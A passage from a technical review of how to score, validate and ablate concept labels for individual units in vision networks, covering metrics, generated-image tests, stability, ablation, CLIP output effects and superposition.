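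Real units show the same pattern. On the output units of a ViT-B/16, where each ImageNet class covers 0.1% of the images, AUC fell for 30% of units in the extra-labels test, and inverse AUC fell for 21% in the missing-labels test. In a network trained to detect bird attributes that each appear in at least 5% of the photographs, both scores fell for every unit in both tests. Researchers rarely know in advance how often a hidden unit is active, so they need a score that also works for rare concepts.

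### Why top images are not enough

Researchers most often evaluate labels by showing people the images that activate a unit most and asking whether the label fits. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this measures only recall. For the pet unit, raters would see dogs and cats and correctly say that "animal" fits every picture, but they would have no way to learn that bears don't activate the unit.

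Most of the human ratings of Network Dissection, CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect are evidence that the labels fit the images that activate a unit most strongly, but they can't show that a label is too broad. *CoSy* also argues that these images may not represent the unit's usual behaviour.

Adding random images doesn't solve the problem if the top images are still heavily overrepresented. Oikarinen and colleagues tested a sampling scheme from research on language models, using 25 images from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones. Correlation passes both tests when every image is equally likely to be selected, but with this sample its score fell for only 60% of units in the extra-labels test. Correlation behaved much like recall because half the sample was top images.

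Human studies measure recall partly because it requires ratings only for the images that activate the unit, whereas most other scores need a concept value for every image. In a random sample, most images would not show the concept, and raters' occasional careless answers could outnumber the true examples. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest showing raters extra images that strongly activate the unit, then correcting the score for the imbalance. Another option is to measure recall with human raters and precision with generated images, then combine the two into an F1 score.

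### Ranking scores on units with known labels

Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the scores on units whose correct labels are known, mostly output units. They scored every pairing of a unit with a candidate label, sorted the pairs from highest to lowest, and used AUPRC to measure how consistently the correct pairs came first. A value of 1 means every correct pair ranked above every incorrect one.

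Averaged over ten setups, correlation scored highest at 0.877, followed by cosine similarity at 0.867, AUPRC at 0.841, and F1 and IoU, both at 0.814. Among the metrics that failed, recall scored only 0.672, but precision at 0.804 and WPMI at 0.800 were close to the lowest passing scores.

Recall's weakness becomes clear when the candidate labels include broader categories. With the 1,000 ImageNet classes alone, most scores, including recall, ranked the labels almost perfectly. When the researchers added 400 units for broader categories, along with the names of those categories, recall fell from 0.999 to 0.083 and MAD from 0.999 to 0.187, while correlation fell only to 0.940. A test that uses only separate classes can therefore make a poor score look reliable.

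### Objections to the tests

Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that passing both tests is a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity, for example, passes both but depends on a unit's average activation. When the researchers added 1 to every activation of the units in the bird network, cosine similarity's result on known labels dropped from 0.90 to 0.04. Such a constant has no functional importance, because the next layer can cancel it out. Correlation was unaffected because it subtracts the mean.

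Random errors may also differ from the mistakes found in real labels. A method is more likely to replace "beagle" with "dog" than with "beagle or any of these 50 unrelated photographs". The researchers therefore repeated the tests on a ViT-B/16 using real broader and narrower categories from WordNet, a database of related word meanings. When the label became too broad, recall still never fell, while IoU and correlation fell for over 99% of units. When it became too narrow, IoU fell for 92% of units and correlation for all of them. Oikarinen and colleagues call the results essentially identical to those with random errors. Mostly the same measures do pass and fail, but the size of the effect can differ considerably. AUC fell for 52% of units with real broader categories, compared with 17% with random ones.

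The result also depends on the required fall of 0.001. In another run on the ViT-B/16, AUC met that threshold for 29% of units, but met a threshold of 0.0001 for 85%. The researchers argue that AUC would fail the lower threshold too if the concepts were rarer, because its fall shrinks towards zero as a concept becomes rarer. IoU's fall is the same however rare the concept is.

A good score is still only as reliable as its concept values. In the experiment with broader categories, the researchers replaced the true labels with SigLIP's estimates. Correlation's result dropped from 0.940 to 0.703 and AUPRC's from 0.884 to 0.751, so AUPRC became the best score. If SigLIP and the model that proposed the label make similar errors, a wrong label may receive a high score. The ranking of the scores might also differ for hidden units, whose correct labels nobody knows.

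### Testing labels on generated images

For many labels, such as "weightlifting" or "shaggy coat", no annotated photographs are available. *CoSy*, short for "concept synthesis", has an image generator make them. It generates images from the label, records the unit's average activation on each one, and does the same for ordinary photographs from the network's validation dataset, which serve as controls. It then compares the two groups using inverse AUC and a version of MAD:

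MAD = (mean on generated images − mean on controls) / standard deviation on controls.

A MAD of 2 means that the generated images activate the unit, on average, two standard deviations more than the controls do. Because images can be generated for almost any phrase, researchers can directly compare methods that use different vocabularies. They can also test a label for something missing from the probe dataset, such as a bird that none of the photographs show.

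To check whether networks respond unusually to artificial images, the researchers generated 50 images for each of 50 ImageNet classes and ran them through four networks. The generated images activated the output units slightly more than real photographs of the same classes, but the two distributions overlapped substantially. The correct class names had an average inverse AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.44 to 0.49 for randomly chosen ones. This shows that the test can distinguish right labels from entirely wrong ones, but not whether it can distinguish them from slightly wrong ones.

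The researchers then evaluated labels for 50 units from a late hidden layer of each of six networks. Each cell gives the inverse AUC followed by the MAD.

| Network (training data) | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (ImageNet) | 0.61 / 0.69 | 0.93 / 3.85 | 0.93 / 3.23 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 0.44 / −0.08 | 0.95 / 4.98 | 0.96 / 4.62 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 0.53 / 0.12 | 0.78 / 1.29 | 0.89 / 1.67 |
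| DINO ViT-S/8 (ImageNet) | 0.59 / 0.37 | 0.95 / 4.59 | 0.73 / 2.70 |
| DenseNet-161 (Places365) | 0.56 / 0.44 | 0.82 / 2.52 | 0.85 / 2.21 |
| ResNet-50 (Places365) | 0.65 / 1.11 | 0.92 / 3.73 | 0.94 / 3.54 |

INVERT often had the highest inverse AUC, but it also chooses its labels by that score. On the convolutional networks, CLIP-Dissect had the higher MAD. MILAN scored close to chance, partly because its labels were bad and partly because labels such as "white areas" or "nothing" are hard to turn into images. In a separate comparison of ResNet-18 layers, scores were generally lower in earlier layers, whose simple patterns are hard to describe in words or generate.

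Generated images also favour labels that are too narrow. For the pet unit, pictures generated from "dog" would activate the unit, and most control photographs would not. "Dog" would score about as well as "pet", because a generator prompted for dogs doesn't produce any cats. Any cats among the controls would lower the score only slightly, because there would be few of them.

Oikarinen and colleagues trace this bias to the concept vector, which marks generated images as showing the concept and control photographs as not showing it, even though some of the photographs do. These missing labels mean that researchers who use generated images need a score that missing labels barely affect. For the same reason, such a score barely changes when the unit's label is too narrow. Zaigrajew and colleagues used the same AUC to evaluate LINE, so LINE's high results don't rule out overly specific labels.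 One remedy is to have a model such as SigLIP assign concept values to all the images, including the controls, although this introduces the model's own errors.

### How far a sample can mislead

Every score is an estimate from a limited number of images. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, from December 2025, gives a limit on how wrong the estimate is likely to be. The researchers treat labelling as machine learning in reverse, a search for a concept that matches a fixed unit rather than for a network that matches fixed labels. This allowed them to adapt a standard result from learning theory.

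The simplest case is accuracy, the share of images on which the unit is active and the concept present, or the unit inactive and the concept absent. For a single concept and *n* images, the estimated accuracy differs from the true accuracy by at least

*r*(δ) = √[ln(2/δ) / (2*n*)]

with a probability of at most δ. If there are *N* candidate concepts, replacing δ with δ/*N* gives a limit that holds for all of them at once with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The estimate for the winning concept may be too high by *r*(δ/*N*), and the estimate for the truly best concept may be too low by the same amount. The winner's true score is therefore at most 2*r*(δ/*N*) below that of the best concept in the set.

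With 50,000 images, 1,200 concepts and δ = 0.05, *r* is √[ln(48,000)/100,000], or about 0.010, so the winner's accuracy is within about 0.021 of the best. Using a list of 20,000 words increases this margin to only 0.023.

The limits for other scores depend on fewer images. For IoU, *n* is the number of images in which the unit is active or the concept is present. With 500 such images, the winning concept's IoU is guaranteed to be within 0.21 of the best concept's, which is too loose to be much use when competing labels differ by a few hundredths. For inverse AUC, the limit is 0.66 for a concept that appears in 0.1% of the 50,000 images, which is more than the difference between chance and a perfect score. These are worst-case limits, and actual errors are usually smaller.

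Rarity had a similar effect in simulations, where inverse AUC and precision had much larger errors than recall and IoU for a concept that appeared in 0.1% of images. (The paper defines precision and recall the other way round.) But on real ImageNet photographs, inverse AUC did much better for output units, perhaps because these units separate their classes so well.

Accuracy has the smallest margin of error, but it fails both the missing-labels and the extra-labels test. Both results come from the many images in which the unit is inactive and the concept is absent. These images make the estimate precise but provide little information about whether the label is right. A small margin of error is therefore not a reason to prefer a score.

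The guarantee assumes that the list of concepts is finite and that the images are drawn independently from the population that matters. The second assumption often fails. Broden, for example, isn't a random sample of the images a network will encounter in use. The guarantee also covers only the concepts on the list, which may not include the right one.

### Whether the label stays the same

A label that changes whenever the images change slightly is unreliable, even if its score is high. The same researchers measure this by bootstrapping. They draw as many images from the probe dataset as it contains, with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. They label the unit using this sample and repeat this 100 times. The share of runs that return a particular concept indicates how stable that label is.

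The method can return a set of concepts instead of only the most frequent one. It starts with the most frequent concept and adds others in order of frequency until the set covers at least 95 of the 100 runs. If the results were "dog" 70 times, "puppy" 20 times and "fur" 10 times, the set would contain all three.

The table shows the average share of runs that returned the most frequent concept, followed by the average number of concepts needed to cover 90% of the runs.

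| Network | CLIP-Dissect | Network Dissection |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.9% / 3.11 | 79.2% / 2.08 |
| ViT-B/16 | 51.2% / 5.93 | 91.3% / 1.34 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 53.7% / 5.61 | 27.8% / 6.99 |

Network Dissection was more stable on two networks, perhaps because it uses the location of a concept within the image. On ConvNeXt-Base, a newer convolutional network, Network Dissection's most frequent label appeared in just over a quarter of the runs. With either method, a single run can easily give a label that a run on another sample of the same data would not.

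Stability doesn't show that a label is correct, since a method that labelled every unit "black" would be perfectly stable. Labels such as "dog" and "puppy" also count as a disagreement, even though they mean nearly the same thing.

The researchers also derive a minimum probability that the set contains the right concept. This minimum holds only if the right concept is on the list and its true score exceeds every other concept's by some margin, which is unknown for a real unit. The proof also treats the runs as independent, although they all draw on the same probe dataset. If that dataset is unrepresentative, every run can be wrong in the same way. The formula in the paper's main text also differs from the one in its appendix. For now, the resampling is more useful for measuring stability in practice than for calculating exact probabilities.

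Bootstrapping takes less computation than 100 separate runs, because the network and CLIP only have to process each image once. For CLIP-Dissect, it added 65 seconds to a 212-second calculation with Broden's concepts, and 349 seconds to a 278-second calculation with 20,000 words. Repeating LINE 100 times would take far more computation, because every run generates new images.

### A procedure for checking a label

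The researcher should set some images aside before labelling begins and check the label only on these. A label tested on the same images used to select it may score well only because it was fitted to them. The set-aside images should resemble those the network will process in use, and there must be enough of them to include the concept. If a concept appears in 0.1% of photographs, a set of 50,000 will contain only about 50 examples.

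The next step is to obtain a concept value for every held-out image and calculate the correlation, or AUPRC if the values come from a model. Human annotations are preferable where they exist. If a model such as SigLIP provides the values, someone should inspect a sample of them. Because the size of a score depends on the images, it helps to calculate the same score for a random label and for slightly broader and narrower labels. If "animal" or "dog" scores as well as "pet", the data don't support "pet" in particular. Generated images can supplement the photographs when those contain too few examples, but a label that is too narrow can still score well on them.

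Repeating the labelling on resampled data shows whether the choice of label was close. If different runs choose different concepts, reporting each concept with its frequency is better than reporting only the most frequent one.

Finally, whoever checks a label should look at images from the middle of the unit's activation range as well as the top. They could compare random images from the top 0.1%, from around the top 1% and 5%, and from near the median. Oikarinen and Weng found that labels often hold only for the strongest activations, as did La Rosa and colleagues. If "dog" fits the strongest activations but the weaker ones come from carpets and lawns, the label should state the range in which it holds.

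## Testing what a unit does to the output

A label can correctly predict when a unit is active without explaining what the network does with the activation. The usual way to find out is ablation. Zaigrajew and colleagues instead removed the labelled concept from the photograph, which tests what activates the unit rather than what the unit does to the output.

### How to ablate a unit

Researchers normally ablate a unit in the layer where they labelled it. For units labelled with objects, this is often the last convolutional layer. In the last block of a vision transformer, only the activation at the class token needs replacing.

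Without retraining the network, the researcher runs it on held-out images twice, once unchanged and once with the unit fixed at the same value for every image. That value is usually zero or the unit's mean activation. Zero suits a ReLU unit that is often off, but if a unit is always active, zero gives the next layer a value that never occurred in training. The mean removes only the variation between images.

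Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, ablated growing numbers of units in convolutional networks and found that setting units to their mean activation did significantly more damage than setting them to zero. One possible reason is that a unit that is off for most images rarely takes a value near its mean.

The next step is to measure the drop in accuracy, both overall and for each class. If all *K* classes have the same number of test images, the overall drop is the average of the class drops:

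overall drop = (1/*K*) Σ (drop for class *c*).

A unit whose removal costs one of 365 classes 50 percentage points, and the others nothing, therefore lowers overall accuracy by only 0.14 points.

When units are removed, some class will do worse by chance, so researchers should compare the largest drop in class accuracy with the largest drop after removing random units. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so a single image changes a class's accuracy by 2 percentage points. Researchers who pick the units that matter most to a class should pick them on one set of images and measure the drop in accuracy on another.

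Ablating every unit separately takes a long time in a large network. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), a study of vision transformers with many of their weights removed, estimates the effect of mean replacement from a gradient:

estimated effect = |∂*z*/∂*a* × (*a* − *ā*)|,

where *z* is the network's score for a class, *a* is the unit's activation and *ā* is its mean. If the gradient is 0.5, the activation 3 and the mean 1, the estimate is a change of 1 in the score. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all its units. The estimate assumes that the score changes in a straight line between *a* and *ā*, so it is best used to choose which units to ablate. It also ignores the sign, and so ranks units that lower the score alongside units that raise it.

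### The dispute over class-selective units

Morcos and colleagues asked whether the units that respond mainly to one class are also the ones a network needs most. They measured class selectivity as

selectivity = (*μ*max − *μ*rest) / (*μ*max + *μ*rest),

where *μ*max is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and *μ*rest is its mean activation on all other classes. A unit that is active for only one class scores 1, and a unit that is equally active for all classes scores 0.

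One study ablated units one at a time in three networks: a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. It measured a unit's importance by how much ablating it increased the network's loss, the error that training minimises, on test images. In the digit network, selectivity and importance had a rank correlation of only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so selective units tended to matter less. Most of this correlation came from early layers, and there was no relationship in later layers. In the ResNet-50, selective units were no more important than others.

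Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that studying them could be misleading. They acknowledged that they had measured selectivity only for classes, not for features such as wheels or snow, which most unit labels describe.

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* repeated the experiment with AlexNet and ResNet-18, but also measured the change in accuracy for each class. In an AlexNet trained on Places, removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 points for "youth hostel" and 15 for "bedroom". Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy for "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy for at least one class by over 10 points, although no single removal lowered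 overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

The study confirmed that removing a more selective unit tends to reduce overall accuracy less, but tends to cause a larger drop in the class it affects most. To see how both can be true, suppose a model has 100 classes, with 100 test images per class, and classifies 70 images in each class correctly. Unit A responds to beds, and unit B responds to vertical edges.

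| | Unit A (beds) | Unit B (vertical edges) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean activation, top class | 9 | 2.2 |
| Mean activation, other classes | 1 | 1.8 |
| Selectivity | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Images lost when removed | 40 bedrooms, 15 hostels | 1 in each of 80 classes |
| Overall drop | 0.55 points | 0.80 points |
| Largest class drop | 40 points | 1 point |

Unit B matters more to overall accuracy, while the network can hardly recognise bedrooms without unit A. The drop in overall accuracy might matter most to someone compressing the network, but explaining why it called a photograph a bedroom requires the drop in accuracy on bedrooms.

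The researchers also rotated the layer at random and removed the resulting mixtures of units one at a time. This caused smaller maximum class drops than removing actual units did, so chance does not explain the large drops.

They then tested whether a unit's label predicts its effect. They trained a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's IoU with each Broden concept, which scene class removing that unit would harm most. The classifier was right for 38.7% of units in two AlexNets it hadn't been trained on, which is far above chance with 365 classes.

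### The units behind one scene class

Bau and colleagues extended the ski resort experiment in VGG-16 from four units to much larger groups. They ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one worsened recognition of ski resorts in the training images, then measured accuracy on held-out images.

| Units removed | Ski resorts against other scenes (chance 50%) | All 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
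|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Without the 20 units most important for recognising ski resorts, the network could barely tell them from other places, although its overall accuracy hardly changed. With only those 20 units left in the layer, it still recognised ski resorts fairly well but almost nothing else. On average across classes, removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced its accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

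Units that were important for many classes also tended to match a Broden-style concept more closely. This fits the idea that the network builds scenes from shared parts, such as snow and trees. This sharing may also explain why units with clear labels can have a modest effect on any one class.

These results show that the units affect the network's output, but they don't confirm the labels. If the "snow" unit detected any smooth white surface, removing it would probably hurt the network's recognition of ski resorts just as much. Ablation therefore can't replace checking the label on new images.

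### Switching units in an image generator

The same team tested units in generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn a list of random numbers into an image. Here the unit comes before the image, so a "tree" unit may help to draw trees rather than detect them. A match between its activation map and the trees in the generated images is still only a correlation. For example, one unit's peak activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a generated kitchen would have a large window, but some kitchens had windows when the unit was inactive.

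Switching off the church generator's 20 tree units removed 53.3% of the tree area and left the buildings much the same. Where a tree had hidden part of a building, the new image showed plausible walls and windows. Some trees remained, which suggests that other units also help produce them.

To insert doors, the researchers set the 20 door units to a high activation at chosen positions in the layer. The new doors matched the building in size and style, and appeared most easily where there had been a window. Almost none appeared in trees or the sky. A unit's effect therefore depends on what the rest of the network is doing, which the label "door" doesn't convey.

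### What ablation misses

Suppose two units both detect snow, and either is enough to recognise a ski resort. Removing one changes nothing, so each looks unimportant when tested alone. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks store some features redundantly in several units. Dropout during training can increase this effect. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units* applied dropout to half of a layer's units at a time and found that, for every unit, the largest drop in accuracy on any class after removing that unit became smaller.

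The remedy is to remove units in groups. In the AlexNet trained on Places, that study removed units one after another, each time choosing the one whose removal most lowered accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered the class's accuracy by 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made almost no difference. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) extends this to groups of connected units across layers. Removing such groups from a vision transformer lowered accuracy by 33.85 points, compared with 0.81 for the same number of random units.

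The result of an ablation also applies only to the images tested. A snow unit may seem useless if the test photographs were taken in summer. Fixing a unit at a constant can also create combinations of activations that never occur in normal use, and some of the damage may come from these combinations rather than from the loss of information.

Finally, ablation can't show whether a network had to learn the unit. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) points out that training had adapted the rest of the network to the unit's presence. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) therefore examined networks trained to have less class selectivity. A unit's role can also change during training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that class selectivity is important for learning in the first epochs, or passes through the training data.

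### Measuring contributions instead of activations

A unit's contribution is the amount by which its activation raises or lowers a chosen output. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) calculated contributions to the score of the network's top class. The simplest method multiplies the activation by the gradient of the score. The paper mainly used Integrated Gradients, a more stable version that averages the gradient over several steps from a baseline to the actual values.

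In ResNet-50, contributions were concentrated in fewer units than activations were, which means that many active units contributed little to the output. Some highly active units lowered the class's score. In early layers, a unit that contributed strongly in favour of the class at some positions tended to contribute just as strongly against it at others. This link was weaker in later layers.

Melander and colleagues then looked for groups of units that contribute together. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites its input as a combination of a few patterns from a large learned set. Each pattern, or mode, assigns a weight to every unit in the layer. Removing 2% of the units, chosen from the two modes most relevant to the class "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. When they kept only the selected units, the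 network could accurately classify black widows but few other classes.

Across ImageNet's classes, modes learned from contributions identified the necessary units more reliably than modes learned from activations. This is partly expected, because contributions and the test both measure effects on the output. The researchers also used images from the same validation set to match modes to classes and to test them, which may make both sets of results somewhat optimistic. In a vision transformer, contributions again did better than activations, but removing units worked less well than in convolutional networks.

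### Labelling units by their output

In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) labelled each unit by comparing what it adds to CLIP's final image vector with CLIP's vectors for words.

In a transformer, each MLP hidden unit adds a fixed vector **w**, multiplied by its activation, to the vector at each position. Its direct effect on the final image vector is almost the same for every image. Most of the useful information instead reaches the class token through later attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention block. Gandelsman and colleagues call this the second-order effect:

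φ = Σ *α* *a* **P** **W** **w**,

where the sum runs over all later heads and all positions. Here *a* is the unit's activation at a position and *α* is the weight that the head gives to that position. The matrix **W** is the head's transformation, and **P** maps the result into the space of CLIP's image and text vectors. Only *α* and *a* depend on the image.

Gandelsman and colleagues compared ablating second-order effects with ordinary ablation in the ninth layer of a twelve-layer CLIP model. Replacing the activations of all the layer's units with their means left ImageNet accuracy at 52.3%, while replacing only their second-order effects left it at 29.6%. They attribute the difference to self-repair, in which later layers compensate for missing information. Ordinary ablation shows how well the network performs without the units, while the second-order effect shows what they contribute when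 nothing is missing.

Each unit had a significant second-order effect on fewer than 2% of images. The effect pointed in roughly the same direction every time, and using one fixed direction per unit hardly reduced accuracy. To label a unit, the researchers approximated this direction as a weighted sum of a few text vectors. For one unit, the leading words were "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent". Another had "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and its strongest effects were on images of cars and boats. Words can have negative weights, so a label may include things that the unit pushes the output away from.

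The overlap between concepts makes a causal test possible. If a unit links elephants to dogs, for example, adding elephants to a picture of a cat might lead CLIP to classify it as a dog. Gandelsman and colleagues used words linked in this way to generate misleading images. CLIP misclassified an average of 22.7 out of 100 generated dogs as deer, compared with 0.3 when the words came from random units and 6.3 when they came from the units' overall effects under ablation. For four other pairs of classes, CLIP misclassified only 5 to 8 images in 100. The researchers had to remove unsuitable images by hand. Their analysis also leaves out a unit's influence on the attention patterns of later heads and its interactions with other units.

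Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, applied a similar idea to a convolutional CLIP model, whose last layer feeds into a set of attention heads. They found that one direction per unit was too simple, because a unit can have different effects through different heads. Replacing each unit's effect with one direction reduced accuracy from 70.7% to 66.9%, while using one direction per pair of unit and head kept it at 70.7%. One unit responded to butterflies in general, but its effect through one head was largest for clothing with butterflies on it. This narrower meaning was visible only in the images, as the leading words for the pair were "butterfly", "roses" (with a negative weight) and "grizzlies".

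Shi and colleagues' method, MICLIP, learns from both the image and the predicted class, and can be used on networks other than CLIP models. To test it, they selected the five units that best matched each ImageNet class, then doubled their activations or set them to zero. The table shows the average change in accuracy on that class, in percentage points.

| Units selected by | ResNet-50, doubled / removed | ViT-B/16, doubled / removed |
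|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | +0.78 / −2.95 | +0.35 / −0.37 |
| CLIP-Dissect | +3.05 / −12.31 | +0.19 / −0.04 |
| MICLIP, image only | +3.71 / −12.63 | +0.12 / −0.18 |
| MICLIP, predicted class only | +5.71 / −17.98 | +0.21 / −0.26 |
| MICLIP, both | +5.32 / −17.24 | +0.18 / −0.04 |

In ResNet-50, information about the output helped to find units that affect it. On a separate test with textures, the version trained only on images did best, while the version trained only on predicted classes did badly. Shi and colleagues cite the poor result to argue that combining images and predicted classes is essential, but the success of the images-only version makes their case weaker than they suggest.

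In ViT-B/16, no method found units whose removal lowered accuracy much, but removing five learned directions per class lowered it by 32 points. The units were the 768 numbers passed from one block to the next, not the hidden units of an MLP block. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) found a similar gap between units and learned directions when changing activations to steer CLIP's output. Single units could steer it toward about 1% of a 5,000-word vocabulary, and learned directions toward about 11%.

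### When the two labels disagree

A label based on the input describes what activates a unit, and a label based on the output describes what the unit changes. The two can differ and both be correct. For example, if a unit responds to water and lowers the score for "street", its input label could be "water" and its output label "not a street". Leaving out either label would misrepresent the unit.

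Output-based labels may also be broader than input-based ones. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) often found this in language models, where combining both kinds of description worked best. If the input label is "beagle" and the output label is "dog", the unit may respond only to beagles but raise the network's score for dogs in general. Showing the network other breeds would test this. If they don't activate the unit, "dog" correctly describes its effect but is too broad a label for what activates it.

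Removing a unit with a clear input label may have no measurable effect on the output. Before dismissing the unit, the researcher should remove it together with similar units and measure the effect on images that contain the concept. If there is still no effect, the layer represents the concept, but the network doesn't appear to use it for this task.

Sometimes a unit strongly affects the output, but no label fits what activates it. The unit may be polysemantic, or the list of candidate words may lack the right concept. An output label such as "bedroom" shows which decision the unit influences, but not what it detects in the image. To explain an error on a particular photograph, someone would still need to find out what activated the unit there.

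## Deciding whether to label single units or learned directions

If no label fits a unit, a combination of several units may be easier to name. Such a combination is called a direction. It gives every unit in the layer a weight, and its activation is the weighted sum of the units' activations. A single unit is also a direction, with a weight of 1 on itself and 0 on all the others. A layer of 256 units therefore has infinitely many directions besides the 256 single units, and it isn't obvious that the single units are the right ones to label.

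In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues concluded that single units are not special, because random combinations of units in later layers seemed just as meaningful. If so, a researcher could still label units, but choosing them over any other set of directions would be arbitrary.

### Rotating a layer

Bau and colleagues tested this conclusion with Network Dissection in 2017. They reasoned that if most directions correspond to a concept, replacing the units with random mixtures of them should change which concepts the method finds, but not how many. If training aligns concepts with individual units, the number should fall.

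They used the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on the 205-category version of Places. To mix its 256 units, they drew a random rotation matrix **Q** and multiplied the activations **a** at each position by it:

**r** = **Q** **a**.

Each new unit is a weighted sum of all 256 old ones. Multiplying by the transpose of **Q** restores the old activations exactly, so a network that does this before its next layer produces the same output as the original for every image and has the same accuracy.

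With only two units, a rotation by 45 degrees gives

*r*₁ = (*a*₁ + *a*₂)/√2 and *r*₂ = (*a*₂ − *a*₁)/√2.

Suppose the first old unit responds to dogs and the second to lamps. The first new unit responds to both, while the second new unit is positive for lamps and negative for dogs. Dissection might label the second new unit "lamp", because dissection uses only the highest activations. When each new unit mixes 256 old units, it is much less likely to match a single concept in this way.

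After the full rotation, the layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. Bau and colleagues also tried partial rotations, which moved the units part of the way towards the random mixtures. The further they rotated the layer, the fewer detectors remained.

The experiment shows that labels depend on the basis, the set of directions that a researcher treats as units. It also shows that accuracy doesn't guarantee readable units, since the two versions of the layer support exactly the same predictions. Szegedy and colleagues may have reached a different conclusion because people easily see a theme in a handful of images, whereas dissection tests each unit on a whole dataset.

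However, the experiment doesn't show that most units respond to only one concept, because a polysemantic unit can still count as a detector. It also compares units only with random directions, which are a weak baseline, so directions chosen to fit the data might still be easier to label than units.

### Why the non-linearity matters

Single units can have a special status because functions such as ReLU act on each of them separately. If two units have inputs of 3 and −3, ReLU turns them into 3 and 0. A 45-degree clockwise rotation would first change the inputs to 0 and −4.2, and ReLU would then turn both into 0. Rotating a layer before its non-linearity therefore changes what the network computes, so training can favour some directions over others.

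The residual stream, the vector that a transformer passes from block to block, has no such non-linearity. Each block reads the stream through weight matrices and adds its output to it. Rotating the stream and adjusting all the matrices to match would leave the network's behaviour almost unchanged, with small differences because normalisation treats some directions differently from others. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) make the same point about language models in *Ablating Archetypes*, where they call the stream's coordinates arbitrary.

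Researchers use "unit" for two kinds of number in a vision transformer. The 3,072 hidden units in each MLP block of ViT-Base pass through GELU one at a time, so there is some reason to expect them to have individual meanings. There is much less reason to expect this of the 768 coordinates of the residual stream. This may be why Shi and colleagues found no stream coordinates in ViT-B/16 whose removal mattered much, although removing learned directions did matter.

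Units behind a non-linearity can specialise without being explicitly trained to. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on artificial data from 25 clusters, each with its own rule for computing the answer, without providing the cluster labels. The weights of 16% of active ReLU units and 78% of active GELU units pointed almost entirely towards the inputs relevant to a single cluster.

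Units with specialised weights did not always have a single meaning. More than half of a unit's squared activation came from its own cluster in 66% of the specialised ReLU units and 46% of the specialised GELU units, or about 10% and 36% of all active units. Photographs don't fall into such well-separated clusters, so these percentages may not carry over to vision networks.

### More concepts than units

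One explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own direction. For this reason, *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines the basic elements of a network's representation as directions. Ideally, each direction would coincide with one unit, but a network with too few units has to use some of them for several concepts.

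Suppose a layer has two units and the network needs to represent three concepts.

| Concept in the image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 |
| Lamp | 0 | 1 |
| Car | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Unit 1 responds to dogs and cars, and unit 2 to lamps and cars, so both are polysemantic. The next layer can still separate the three concepts. Subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 gives 1 for a dog, −1 for a lamp and 0 for a car, so this direction is positive only for dogs. The reverse subtraction detects lamps. To detect cars, which activate each unit at 0.7, the next layer can multiply both activations by 0.7, add them and subtract 0.7. The result is 0.28 for a car and 0 for a dog or a lamp.

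The scheme fails if a dog and a lamp appear together. Both units then have an activation of 1, and the car detector outputs 0.7, more than it does for an actual car. Superposition therefore works best for concepts that rarely occur together. If concepts are rare enough, such errors barely affect the network's performance, and the benefit of representing more concepts can outweigh them.

Units may be polysemantic for reasons other than superposition. A network with enough units to give each concept its own could still spread concepts over mixtures of units, as Bau and colleagues suspect happens with batch normalization.

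### How well people can read units

If a shortage of units causes polysemanticity, larger networks should have more readable units. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, using 767 units from nine networks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs, and others on 400 million captioned images.

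The test measures whether people can predict a unit's behaviour, without asking them to name a concept. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely activated it. They then chose which of two new images activated the unit more. Thirty people judged each unit, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

When shown photographs as examples, participants answered correctly about 80% of the time, and accuracy differed little between networks. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (2014), and the ViT and ConvNeXt scored lower. For every network, feature visualizations, which are synthetic images optimised to excite a unit, helped participants less than photographs did.

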